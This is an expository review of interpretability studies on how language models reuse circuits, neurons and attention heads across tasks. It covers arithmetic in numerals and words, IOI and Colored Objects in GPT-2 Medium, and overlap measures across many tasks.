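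The group made a second version of each problem by swapping plus and minus signs, so that 44 + 22 became 44 − 22. They recorded the model's own answer to each version, right or wrong, and measured how strongly the model's output favored the first answer over the second. They scaled this measure to be 1 on the original problem and 0 on the swapped one. Attribution patching then gave each MLP neuron a score estimating its contribution to the measure. Scores based on the correct answers would have described a circuit that could solve the problem, but a model that usually fails may not be using that circuit.

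For each format, the circuit consists of the 1% of neurons with the highest average scores. The group compared each verbal circuit with the numeric one:

| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the numeric circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 87.4% | |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.145 share about a quarter of their neurons. Two random selections would share about 1%. The same order of overlap held in every model. Models with more overlap were also more accurate in English (r = 0.75) and Spanish (r = 0.58), but the trend in Italian was not statistically significant. With only 13 models, these correlations could reflect another difference between the models, such as size.

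Comparing problems within one model avoids this difficulty. For each problem, de Varda and colleagues calculated a *loading*, which measures how much the model relies on its numeric circuit:

loading = sum, over the neurons in the numeric circuit, of their attribution scores on that problem.

Suppose a circuit has three neurons with invented scores of 0.3, 0.15 and −0.05. Its loading is their sum, 0.4. Because the preference runs from 0 to 1, this means that patching these neurons alone would restore an estimated 40% of it. The other 60% must come from elsewhere in the model.

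Problems that the models solved had higher loadings than those they got wrong. This relation was statistically significant for 12 of the 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian. The group also patched the numeric circuit directly to check that the result did not depend on the approximation in attribution patching. In 35 of 38 model-language combinations, the model was more likely to have solved the problems on which direct patching restored more of the preference.

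Low loading predicts failure better than high loading predicts success. Accuracy was close to zero when loading was low. It rose as loading rose, but the outcome also became less certain. Suppose a model solves 2% of the problems with low loading and 55% of those with high loading. Predicting failure for the first group would be right 98% of the time, while predicting success for the second would be right only 55%.

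This pattern is expected if the numeric circuit is necessary but not sufficient. A model that bypasses the circuit has few other ways to add, but a model that uses it can still misread a number word or make a mistake when writing the answer. De Varda and colleagues do not identify these other causes of error. The month questions give one example, since Llama often computed the right sum and then named the wrong month.

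Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, had found a related effect in problems with three numbers, such as the difference between one number and the ratio of two others. They fine-tuned the language model Pythia 2.8B on a small set of these problems, which raised its accuracy to about 40%. After this training, but not before, the middle and late MLP blocks at the last position strongly affected the answer, as they do in two-number problems. The fine-tuned model thus appears to solve the new problems in the same part of the network where it usually does arithmetic, though the experiment does not show that it uses the same neurons.

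Much of the difference between the low overlap for number words and the shared core that *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* describes could come from the choice of problems. That study used only problems that the models had solved, while de Varda and colleagues averaged over all problems, and most of the verbal answers were wrong. When they selected problems for Llama 3.1 8B so that its accuracy was 80% in every format, the circuit from each format predicted success in all the others. A circuit built only from numeric problems that the model got wrong predicted almost nothing. They interpret these results as evidence of a shared arithmetic circuit that the model uses to different degrees depending on the format.

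Loading also varies between problems in the same format. The model may rely heavily on the numeric circuit for one English sum and very little for the next, so a single list of units for "addition in English" averages over different computations. Good results on numerals are therefore weak evidence about the same sums in words, even when researchers understand the model's numeric circuit well. Measuring the loading can identify many likely failures without an answer key, but the model's uncertainty about its next token can be a better warning sign. In Llama 3.1 8B, this uncertainty explained about as much of the variation in accuracy as loading did in English, and considerably more in Spanish and Italian.

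## Attention heads that serve more than one task

Sums, dates and tables all involve addition, so a model has an obvious reason to use the same neurons for them. Tasks that look unrelated are a harder test of reuse. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two such tasks head by head. It responds to a common criticism of circuit research, that if a model handles every task differently, a complete collection of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model.

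One task was indirect object identification (IOI), from Wang and colleagues' study of GPT-2 small. A typical prompt mentions Matthew and Robert and ends with "Robert gave a ring to", so the right answer is "Matthew". The other task was Colored Objects, in which a list of three things on a table, such as "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter", is followed by a question like "What color is the pencil?" A solved example with other objects comes first to show the model that it should answer with a colour. The tasks differ in grammar and subject, but both require the model to choose one of several words it has already read and copy it.

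GPT-2 small does badly at Colored Objects, so the group used GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. In IOI, this model always gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. In Colored Objects, it always answered with one of the three listed colours but was right only 49.6% of the time.

### Two circuits in GPT-2 Medium

Merullo and colleagues traced both circuits with path patching, a form of activation patching in which a change to one head can reach only a chosen later part of the model. They first looked for heads that directly affect the logits, then for heads that affect those heads, and continued backwards. The circuits they found have similar steps:

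| Step | IOI | Colored Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a repeated word | "Robert" occurs twice | "pencil" occurs twice |
| Send a signal to the last position | Three inhibition heads signal which name to avoid | Three content gatherer heads signal which object the question is about |
| Copy a word | Mover heads copy "Matthew" | Mover heads copy "blue" |
| Lower a wrong answer | A negative mover head lowers the logit of "Robert" | No important head |

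Duplicate token heads and induction heads perform the first step in both tasks. In IOI, the inhibition heads steer the mover heads' attention away from the repeated name, as in GPT-2 small. In Colored Objects, the content gatherers steer that attention towards the right colour. Blocking the content gatherers from attending to the question reduced accuracy to 35%, about chance for three colours. Doing the same to three random heads from those layers had no effect.

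The group then compared the most important 2% of heads at each step. Of the 32 heads that appear in at least one circuit, 25 (78%) appear in both. The three inhibition heads and the negative mover head appear only in IOI, and the three content gatherer heads appear only in Colored Objects. Two random sets of this size would share about two heads.

Some pairs of tasks overlap less. In the greater-than task, the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should choose a number above 32. The circuit for this task has 18 components. IOI uses three of them (17%) and Colored Objects uses four (22%). These percentages exaggerate the contrast because nine of the 18 components are MLP blocks, which the method left out of the IOI and Colored Objects circuits. They also understate it because they divide by the size of one circuit instead of the two circuits combined. If we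 count only heads and divide by the combined total, the overlaps are about 9% and 12%.

In a fourth task, naming a country's capital, four of the seven heads in the circuit were mover heads that also appear in the IOI and Colored Objects circuits. Mover heads are therefore part of a wide range of circuits, and some may serve nearly every task.

### Repairing one task with heads from another

The four heads that appear only in the IOI circuit are also active in Colored Objects, but they don't help. The inhibition heads spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the solved example, without attending more to the wrong colours. Replacing their outputs with those from another prompt improved the logit difference by 1% to 3%. The negative mover head mostly attends to the first token, which is often a sign that a head is idle.

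Merullo and colleagues reasoned that these heads might work if they attended to the right words. The researchers forced all four heads to divide their attention at the last position equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover head raised it to 78.1%.

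The rise in accuracy is not very informative by itself, because the experimenters had to know the answer to point the heads at the wrong colours. The negative mover head lowers the logit of any word it attends to, so pointing it at the wrong colours was bound to raise accuracy. The inhibition heads are a better test, because in IOI they work mainly by redirecting the mover heads. They did the same in Colored Objects, where the mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by an average of 8.7%, while their attention to the right colour stayed high or increased. The mover heads' contribution to the right answer roughly tripled.

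The repair took a causal connection found in IOI, activated it in another task, and produced the predicted effect. This is stronger evidence of a common mechanism than the 78% overlap, which would be the same if the shared heads did unrelated work in each task.

The repair also shows how much a circuit's boundary can depend on the input. The inhibition heads are outside the Colored Objects circuit because they don't normally help with that task, but their connection to the mover heads still works there. Merullo and colleagues speculate that the model uses these heads too early, before it has fully identified which object the question is about.

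The 78% is not an estimate for two arbitrary tasks, because Colored Objects was chosen for having a solution that seemed similar to that of IOI. The figure may not hold for larger models either. In a preliminary comparison of the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task, the two tasks shared five heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. However, five of the ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL performed the same function in Colored Objects, four as movers and one as a negative mover. Larger models have more heads that can perform the same function, so two tasks may use the same kind of head without using the same heads.

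### Sequences and string edits

More closely related tasks can also have circuits that are only partly interchangeable. Lan and Barez (2023), in *Interpreting Shared Circuits for Ordered Sequence Prediction in a Large Language Model*, studied how GPT-2 small continues sequences of numerals, number words and months. A prompt might say that one person was born in February, another in March and another in April, and the model should give May for the next person. For each type of sequence, they removed components until only those needed to keep about 80% of the logit difference were left. They then ran each circuit on all three tasks, along with the IOI circuit for comparison:

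| Circuit | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |
| IOI | −7% | −16% | −9% |

Scores can exceed 100% because some of the removed heads push the model away from the right answer. The sequence circuits clearly share something that the IOI circuit lacks. The numerals circuit can continue months, but the months circuit does poorly on numerals. All but one of the heads in the numerals circuit are also in the number words circuit, which suggests that number words need the same machinery plus some extra steps.

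Three of the shared heads seem to have distinct roles. One detects neighbouring members of a sequence, another passes on information about the most recent ones, and the third attends to the last member and promotes the next. Removing any one of the three from a circuit reduced performance on each task by between 28% and 73%. The third head behaves differently for months. Given a numeral, it promotes the next numeral 87% of the time, but given "August", it promotes words such as "eighth" and "ninth" and no months. In most prompts, the right answer appeared only after the MLP block in the same layer, so that block is probably mainly responsible for finding the next member.

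*Circuit Compositions* tests whether circuits can be combined. It uses a 58-million-parameter transformer trained on ten string-editing operations, which is closer to the small multi-task networks discussed earlier than to a pretrained language model. The paper identifies a circuit of individual neurons for each operation. Most pairs of circuits overlap by 0.20 to 0.30, but this is hard to interpret because the circuits are large. The largest keeps 39% of the neurons, and two random sets of that size would overlap by about 0.24.

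The circuits for reversing a string, swapping its ends and moving its first symbol to the end overlapped more, by 0.36 to 0.42, but they performed each other's tasks worse than some pairs with less overlap. A good score on another task can also be misleading if the two tasks often require the same output. The circuit for copying a string simply copied it when tested on the swap task. Its cross-task faithfulness was 0.64 overall, but only 0.01 on the symbols where the two tasks have different answers.

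The researchers then merged pairs of circuits by keeping every neuron that was in either one. The "echo" operation, for example, turns A B C into A B C C. Neither the circuit for repeating a whole string nor the circuit for reversing one can do this, but the merged circuit did it with 78% accuracy. Merging also made some circuits worse at their original task. The reversal circuit reversed strings with 96% accuracy alone, but only 45% when merged with the swap circuit. The merged circuits suggest some modularity, but it isn't clear how they perform the new tasks. Any merged circuit also contains more of the original model than either circuit alone, and the original model could already do all ten operations.

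### Heads shared across languages and prompts

There is also evidence of reuse when the task stays the same but its wording changes completely. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) cites earlier work that found similar circuits for subject–verb agreement across languages in Google's Gemma 2B.

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared prompts that describe a task ("The capital city of Japan is") with prompts that demonstrate the same task through examples ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). They looked for heads whose output, translated into the vocabulary, names the task, such as a head that promotes words like "cities" when the task is naming capitals. Across 17 tasks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an average of 73% of these *lexical task heads* were the same for both kinds of prompt.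 The criterion was fairly loose, since a head counted if one of its top ten words described the task in at least 10% of prompts.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the heads did the same work by copying the heads' average activations into a bare prompt, "Japan:", and scaling them up. Activations from descriptions and from examples improved accuracy by similar amounts. Activations from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, didn't have this effect, even when the two tasks shared some heads. One head in layer 16 promotes "cities" when the task is to name a capital and "companies" when the task is to name a product's maker. It seems to perform the same general function in both cases, but with different content.

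The shared heads also help explain why some wordings work better than others. Prompts that the model answered correctly activated more of these heads, and more strongly. Boosting the heads fixed some of the failures. De Varda and colleagues found a similar pattern in arithmetic, where models often failed on problems for which they made little use of the numeric circuit.

*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) works out a mechanism on one task and then searches ordinary text for other uses, whereas the studies above began with a list of tasks to compare. The task was for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write a sentence of a given length ending in a given word, such as a ten-word sentence ending in "telescope". Three heads in layer 18 read the target length from the prompt, and their combined output grows steadily as the end of the sentence approaches.

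The same heads also appear to be involved when the prompt doesn't state a length. If a prompt contains several random strings of equal length, the model predicts that the next one will be the same length. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the activations at the symbols that close the earlier strings with activations from a prompt with shorter strings. The model then predicted that the new string would end at about the shorter length. The heads' input represented lengths similarly for sentences, random strings and DNA sequences. The search of ordinary text found further uses, including predicting where a tweet quoted in a news article ends and formatting tables. Counting down to an end point plausibly describes all of these uses.

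### One head, different facts

The fact that two tasks use the same head is weak evidence about what the head does in each. Different tasks usually use different text, so a difference in the head's behavior could be due to the text or the task. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, separated these two causes by changing only the question.

Mohapatra and Bassett's prompts state whether each of three links is present: A to B, B to C, and A to C. One question is whether the path from A through B to C is complete, and another is whether the direct link from A to C exists. In each of five models, they chose three heads at increasing depth, here called H1, H2 and H3. They shifted a head's output slightly in opposite directions and measured the effect on later parts of the model.

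These effects depended on the question. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, H1's influence on H3 more than doubled when the question was about the direct link instead of the path, while its influence on a later point in the residual stream fell by about a fifth. The size of the change varied greatly between models. When the influences among the three heads are treated as a vector, changing the task rotated that vector by 31 degrees in Qwen3-14B but by only 0.5 degrees in Gemma-2-9B.

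Mohapatra and Bassett then changed the task without changing any text. For this they used two simpler questions, whether the link in fact 1 is present and whether the link in fact 2 is present. They edited the activations of Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B as follows:

1. They ran each model on reference prompts with both questions. Facts 1 and 2 were either both true or both false, so the two questions always had the same answer.
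2. They subtracted the activations for the fact 1 question from those for the fact 2 question, just before layer 12, and averaged the differences. The resulting vector represents which fact to read, without favouring either answer.
3. They added this vector to the activations on new prompts that asked about fact 1.

The models then answered as if the question had been about fact 2. This happened on all 512 test prompts where the two questions required different answers, counting edits in both directions. Random edits of the same size changed no answers.

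The edit also changed which fact the heads responded to. The table shows how much H3's output in Gemma changed, as a mean squared difference, when one of the facts in the prompt was reversed. The written question was about fact 1 throughout:

| Reversed fact | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Fact 1 | 16.42 | 0.14 |
| Fact 2 | 0.21 | 16.67 |
| Fact 3 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

H3 went from responding almost entirely to fact 1 to responding almost entirely to fact 2. Most heads in the later layers of both models shifted in the same direction. H3 may not have a new function, since it could be passing on the requested fact in both cases, just as a mover head copies names in IOI and colours in Colored Objects. Whether its function has changed depends on how generally one describes it.

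A more demanding test asks whether the connection between two heads changes with the task. For each prompt, Mohapatra and Bassett nudged H2 along two directions and recorded how H3 responded. From this they built a linear map that predicts H3's response to a change in H2,

M = ½ (b₁a₁ᵀ/|a₁|² + b₂a₂ᵀ/|a₂|²),

where a₁ and a₂ are the changes in H2's output and b₁ and b₂ are the resulting changes in H3's. They made one map before the edit and one after it. They then gave H2 the output it would have had if one of the facts were different, and used the maps to predict the effect on H3.

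The map for the current task predicted the change in H3 better than the average of the two maps did, with a mean squared error 53.6% lower in Gemma and 5.0% lower in Qwen. If the connection were the same for both tasks, the two should have predicted equally well. In Gemma, the map for the current task had 18% of the error of predicting no change in H3, and the average map had about 40%. In Qwen, the figures were 81% and 85%, so neither map predicted much of the change.

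The result for Gemma is good evidence that the same change in H2 affects H3 differently depending on the task. But the researchers tested each map only on the prompt it came from, so the experiment doesn't show that the maps would work on new prompts. Restoring either head alone to its output before the edit reversed at most 1.6% of the change in the answer, so the switch between tasks must involve many other components.

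### Different circuits for one task

The circuit for a single task can also change from prompt to prompt. Wang and colleagues saw the IOI circuit behave differently when both names occurred twice. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) cites later work by Nainani and colleagues as evidence that models reuse components across variants of a prompt, but Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a study in which the IOI circuit failed systematically on some ordinary inputs. They also report that Franco and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt and found that these circuits fall into families. If so, a single circuit for the whole task may be an average over several different ones.

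Li and colleagues found that the order of the symbols in a prompt can change how much an effect depends on a single head. They gave Pythia-410M long strings of the letters B and C and measured how the number of Bs affected its preference between two unrelated words. Removing one head eliminated about 90% of the effect when all the Bs came first, but removing twelve heads eliminated only 66% when all the Cs came first.

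The group also tested whether the eight heads selected for one order could reproduce the effect in another. Scores ranged from 0.89 to −0.84, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than leaving the model alone. Some heads were still useful well beyond these artificial prompts. The group selected eight heads using only strings of letters, and removing them lowered accuracy on a task about short written reports by 8.2 percentage points. Removing random heads lowered it by 0.8 points.

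A shared head can do different things in two tasks. Circuits can also carry out the same computation with different parts. Bayat Makou and colleagues showed this with a copying task in which the model reads A B C D and later A B C, and should then predict D. They divided the vocabulary into four bands, from rare to common tokens, and searched for a circuit in each band and in a mixed sample. They ran each search three times in each of five Pythia models and found 75 circuits.

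The models appear to copy rare and common words in similar ways, although the circuits for different bands contained different connections and those for rare tokens were larger. When the group tested the circuits on other bands, the connections that seemed specific to one band generally helped with the others too. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most bands shared alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Exchanging internal activations between bands also showed that the representations were interchangeable.

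The differences probably come from the search method, which removes connections one at a time if the model can do without them. When two connections can do the same work, the method needs to keep only one, and small differences between prompts can determine which. Repeated searches within the same band also produced different circuits. To check that the tests could detect a real difference, the group trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, each relying on different components. The tests correctly distinguished the circuits for the two rules.

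The way researchers test a circuit can hide this problem. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including those the search had rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. They found similar results in a smaller set of tests on subject–verb agreement. However, they compared only connections between whole components, so the model might still use different features for rare and common words inside the same component.

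## Circuit overlap measured across many tasks

Merullo and colleagues found that the circuits for two tasks in GPT-2 Medium share 78% of their attention heads. The circuits for any two tasks might share most of their heads, so to learn whether this overlap is unusual, researchers have to apply the same method to many tasks, some related and some not.

Four recent studies measured circuit overlap across six to 46 tasks each, and their conclusions seem to conflict. One reports that performance on a task drops about as much when another task's circuit is removed as when its own is. Another reports that language models divide work among neurons much as the human brain divides it among regions.

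### Four measures and a chance level

*Overlap* is the number of units that two circuits share, divided by the number in either. For circuits A and B,

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Two circuits of 100 units that share 50 have an overlap of 50/150, or 0.33.

Some overlap arises by chance. Suppose a model has N units, and two random sets each contain a fraction p of them. Each unit in the first set has a probability p of being in the second, so the sets share about p²N units and together contain about 2pN − p²N. The expected overlap is therefore about

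p²N / (2pN − p²N) = p / (2 − p).

The overlap expected by chance is 5% for circuits that each contain 10% of the model, but only 0.05% for circuits that each contain 0.1%. An overlap of 5% is therefore unremarkable for the larger circuits but a hundred times the chance level for the smaller ones.

*Consistency* matters because a task's circuit summarises many examples, and the summary is only useful if those examples mostly rely on the same units. Let C_i be the circuit for example i, and let S be the set of units that appear in at least half of these circuits. Then

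consistency = average over all examples of |S ∩ C_i| / |C_i|.

*Specificity* compares the effects of ablations. Let d(A, B) be the accuracy that task A loses when the model has to work without B's circuit. Then

specificity gap of A = d(A, A) − average of d(A, B) over all other tasks B.

A gap near zero means that A depends on its own circuit no more than on the other tasks' circuits.

*Cross-task faithfulness* measures how well B's circuit can perform task A when everything outside the circuit is corrupted:

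faithfulness = (m_A(C_B) − m_A(∅)) / (m_A(M) − m_A(∅)).

This is the same fraction of recovered performance as before, except that task B's circuit, C_B, performs task A. M is again the intact model, and ∅ is the fully corrupted one.

Overlap and faithfulness can lead to different conclusions because overlap counts every unit equally. Two circuits of 100 units that share only ten have an overlap of 5%, but those ten units might account for most of the performance on both tasks. Two other circuits might share 90 units and still fail at each other's tasks because each lacks a unit that the other task requires.

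### Whole components and single neurons

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measures overlap, consistency and specificity in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with up to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks are two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, indirect object identification (IOI), multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions.

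The researchers scored every unit on 1,000 examples of each task and kept the top 10% for each example. They did this separately for components and MLP neurons, using both attribution patching with averaged gradients and relevance patching, which uses a modified backward pass that conserves the total score from layer to layer.

| Measure | Components, averaged gradients | Components, relevance patching | Neurons, averaged gradients | Neurons, relevance patching |
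|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap (points of accuracy) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Component circuits are stable from one example to the next, but we can infer little from them about which task the model is doing. Neuron circuits matter much more to their own task, but few neurons recur across its examples. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros produced a similar pattern.

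The makeup of the component circuits explains much of this result. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, including 26 MLP blocks, so a circuit with 10% of them contains 24 components. For addition, the circuits contained an average of 23.7 MLP blocks and 0.3 attention heads. Two random selections of 24 blocks from 26 would overlap by about 86%, far more than the 5% that the general formula gives for 10% of all components. Removing nearly all the MLP blocks will also make the model fail at most tasks, whichever task was used to select them.

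The Llama and Qwen circuits contain more attention heads, but MLP blocks are still heavily overrepresented. In Llama-3.2-3B, they make up about 4% of the components but up to 41% of a circuit. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so the same block can be necessary for two tasks that use entirely different neurons within it.

Addition was a partial exception. For this test, the researchers kept only the components that appeared in every example's circuit, then divided each pair of circuits into a shared part and two exclusive parts. Losing the shared part did the most damage for every task except addition. Without the components exclusive to addition, the models lost 95% of their accuracy on addition but only 25% on the other tasks. The components exclusive to each of the other five tasks mattered about as much to other tasks as to their own, or more. Addition also had a specific circuit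 in most models when the researchers kept only the top 1% of components.

In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits share 17 components (14 MLP blocks and three attention heads). One head places 76% of its attention on the start-of-text marker and may be idle. Another places 74% on the body of the prompt, much of it on words that matter for the task, such as the digits in addition and the names in IOI. This second head may be a general tool for finding relevant words, but the evidence comes from attention patterns on 16 prompts per task. The researchers did not work out what the 14 MLP blocks do.

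Component circuits also became less consistent as a model trained. The researchers followed OLMo-2-1B through pretraining and counted a component as part of a task's circuit only if it appeared in 95% of examples. Consistency was 44% to 67% during the first 32 billion tokens and no more than 26% late in the main training stage. However, the model answered several of these tasks at chance level for most of training, so the early circuits may not describe a working method. The decline therefore may not mean that broad training makes a model's use of its components more varied.

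### Finer units and different scoring methods

Components may be too coarse a unit and neurons too fine, so the researchers looked for one that is both consistent and specific. They tried features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. In Gemma 2 2B, the only model in which they tested features, average consistency was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, while components scored at least 91% on every task. Most of the improvement over neurons came from addition, where consistency rose from 4% to 41%. The average specificity gap, as a share of each task's normal accuracy, was 28.3% for features and 29.7% for neurons.

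Circuits made of features were smaller than circuits made of neurons, averaging 226 units compared with 2,242. The feature circuits were about as necessary and as specific as the neuron circuits, so their advantage was a shorter description.

On IOI, the model kept its perfect accuracy when the researchers removed the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the examples. When they instead removed the top 10% of features for each individual example, the probability of the right name fell by a factor of at least 160,000. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. A low consistency score can therefore mean that the features shared across examples do not include the ones that solve the task.

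The scoring method makes a surprisingly large difference. With averaged gradients, the component circuits of two different tasks overlap by 0.56 on average. For the same task, the two methods find component circuits that overlap by only 0.23 and neuron circuits that overlap by only 0.16. Neither method's circuit can therefore be treated as the definitive set of units that a task uses. The contrast between components and neurons is more reliable because both methods show it.

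### Groups of tasks in larger models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Eight of the tasks concern language, 20 formal reasoning, nine physical reasoning and nine social reasoning (reasoning about other minds). These categories come from neuroscience, which has found that partly separate brain networks support the four abilities.

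Each example came in two versions with different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", and the group kept only pairs that the model answered correctly. For each task, they used attribution patching to select the 0.1% of MLP neurons that best explained the difference, which came to between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

Two tasks from the same domain overlapped by 12.9% on average, and two from different domains by 3.0%. For sets of equal size, tasks therefore share about 23% of their top neurons within a domain and 6% across domains. Clustering the tasks by overlap, without domain labels, recovered the domains fairly well. The domains mostly used different neurons in the same middle and late layers, though neurons for language tasks also appeared in early layers.

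Han and colleagues then tested whether these neurons affect the model's accuracy. While the model worked on one task, they replaced the values of another task's top neurons with those they would have on the alternative version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and 2.5% when they didn't. Language neurons were the most selective, with a loss of 20.4% on other language tasks and less than 0.5% elsewhere. Social reasoning showed the smallest loss within its domain, 7.9%, which was not statistically significantly different from the 2.0% loss elsewhere.

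These losses partly reflect the kind of ablation used, because a neuron given its value from the alternative problem supports the wrong answer. Using average values instead in Qwen2.5-32B reduced the loss from 32.9% to 8.0% within formal reasoning and from 14.9% to 1.8% within physical reasoning. The neurons still affected their own domain more than the others, but the model kept most of its performance without the information they carry.

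Tasks in the same domain also tend to have similar wording, which could produce overlap without any shared reasoning. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same prompt format, with two solved examples. To check for this, the team measured how similar the prompts were in meaning. Grouping tasks by prompt similarity recovered the domains much less well than grouping them by neurons, and being in the same domain still predicted overlap after accounting for prompt similarity. This effect was considerably weaker with the similarity measure that compares whole sentences than with the three that compare words, so wording may explain part of the result.

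GPT-2 small can do the language tasks but fails at nearly all the reasoning tasks. In its neurons, the language tasks were separate from the rest, but the three kinds of reasoning were not clearly separate from each other. Differences between the prompts alone are therefore not enough to separate the kinds of reasoning.

The group suggests that models separate domains because this prevents interference. A detective story may require grammar, logic, physics and an understanding of motives at the same time, and mixed representations could corrupt one another. Training on one domain could also damage skills in another if both depended on the same neurons. The experiments don't test this explanation, but they show that separation can arise without the energy costs that might favour it in a brain.

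### Grammar, reasoning and arithmetic

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for a single language network and did not find one. They compared five tasks that require correct language with five that use language for something else. The first group includes subject–verb agreement, forming the plurals of invented words and naming the category that roses belong to. The second includes IOI, Colored Objects and recalling capital cities.

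The study covered five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Its circuits consist of edges, the connections through which one component affects another. For each task, it used the smallest circuit that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. Average circuit size ranged from 0.71% of all edges for subject–verb agreement to 3.00% for Colored Objects.

The median overlap was 0.15 between two language tasks and 0.11 between a language task and a non-language task. If all language tasks used one network, the overlap between them should be much higher. Closely related tasks overlapped more. Naming a country's capital and naming the country from its capital had an overlap of 0.43, and three tasks that require keeping track of people or objects averaged 0.27.

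Hanna and colleagues considered whether the circuits for reasoning tasks overlap with those for language tasks only because the reasoning tasks are written in language. In Llama 3 8B, they added two tasks without ordinary sentences: bare arithmetic and repeating the last of four random tokens. The average overlap between these tasks and the language tasks was still 0.09.

Every circuit contained every MLP block, and most of the edges common to all tasks ran between MLP blocks. This "MLP backbone" extends through the full depth of the models, so it can't be just an early stage that processes the input words. Removing it from the comparison shrank the circuits by half or more, while the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. Because overlap is a ratio, a similar value for much smaller circuits means that they share far fewer edges. The group concludes that the backbone accounts for most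 of the overlap, but not all.

Cross-task faithfulness gave a clearer division. The median score was 0.11 when one language task's circuit was used to perform another language task, and 0.14 between two of the other tasks. Across the two groups, the medians were 0.01 and 0.05. Clustering by these scores put all five language tasks together. The division was clearer still when the researchers repeated the analysis with whole components and with individual entries of the components' output vectors. But a circuit that recovers only 11% of the performance on another language task is hardly a general language network. The scores show some similarity among the language tasks, but most of what each task needs lies outside the others' circuits.

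Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, looked more closely at arithmetic, and varied the notation and the instruction separately. A model might have to calculate "2 * 1 + 3", calculate the same expression in words, or just write the expression out in words. They used five models with up to 8 billion parameters and kept the top 2.5% of edges for each task. These are some of the cross-task faithfulness scores for Qwen3-8B:

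| Source of the circuit | Calculation in numerals | Calculation in words | Subject–verb agreement | Naming categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation in numerals | 0.60 | 0.53 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Calculation in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Writing expressions in words | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.13 | 0.25 |
| Naming categories | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.94 |

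The two calculation circuits are almost interchangeable, but neither works for subject–verb agreement. De Varda and colleagues found a fairly small overlap between the neurons for numerals and those for number words, but edges between whole components are a coarser unit than neurons, so two tasks can use the same edge with different neurons at either end.

The separation is less complete in the other direction. The circuit for naming categories recovers 0.29 on calculation in numerals, about half as much as the calculation circuit does. In Llama-3.1-8B, the category circuit recovers 0.34 and the calculation circuit recovers 0.58. In Gemma 2 2B, the three language circuits recover at most 0.09 on calculation. So some edges in the larger models' language circuits also help with calculation, while the calculation circuits omit much of what the language tasks require.

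The circuit for writing expressions in words also does surprisingly well at calculation. Kisako and colleagues suspect that this circuit, at 2.5% of the edges, includes edges that its easy task doesn't need. When they used the smallest circuit that recovered 85% of performance on its own task, its scores on other tasks fell, and arithmetic and language remained separate.

They also looked for shared circuitry between parsing tasks. One task asks which part of "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first, and another asks for the main word of the smallest phrase in a short sentence. Both require finding a group within a longer sequence, but neither task's circuit did well on the other task. In Qwen3-8B, the scores were 0.14 and 0.18. The circuit for parsing expressions scored only 0.24 on calculation. The group suggests that the models may not use parsing as a separate step in arithmetic, which would fit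 the evidence for heuristics.

### Why the results differ

The overlap figures are hard to compare until one adds the chance level for each circuit size:

| Study | Unit | Share of units in a circuit | Chance overlap | Average or median overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* | Component | about 10% | about 5% | 56% |
| Hanna and colleagues | Edge | 0.7% to 3% | at most 1.5% | 11% |
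| Han and colleagues | Neuron | 0.1% | 0.05% | 12.9% within domains, 3.0% across |

All these values are well above chance. Even tasks from different domains share about 60 times as many top neurons as random selection would predict. The studies report similar overlap for tasks within a group, at 15% of edges for two language tasks and 12.9% of neurons for two tasks in one domain. They differ mainly on unrelated tasks, where the overlap is 11% for edges and 3% for neurons.

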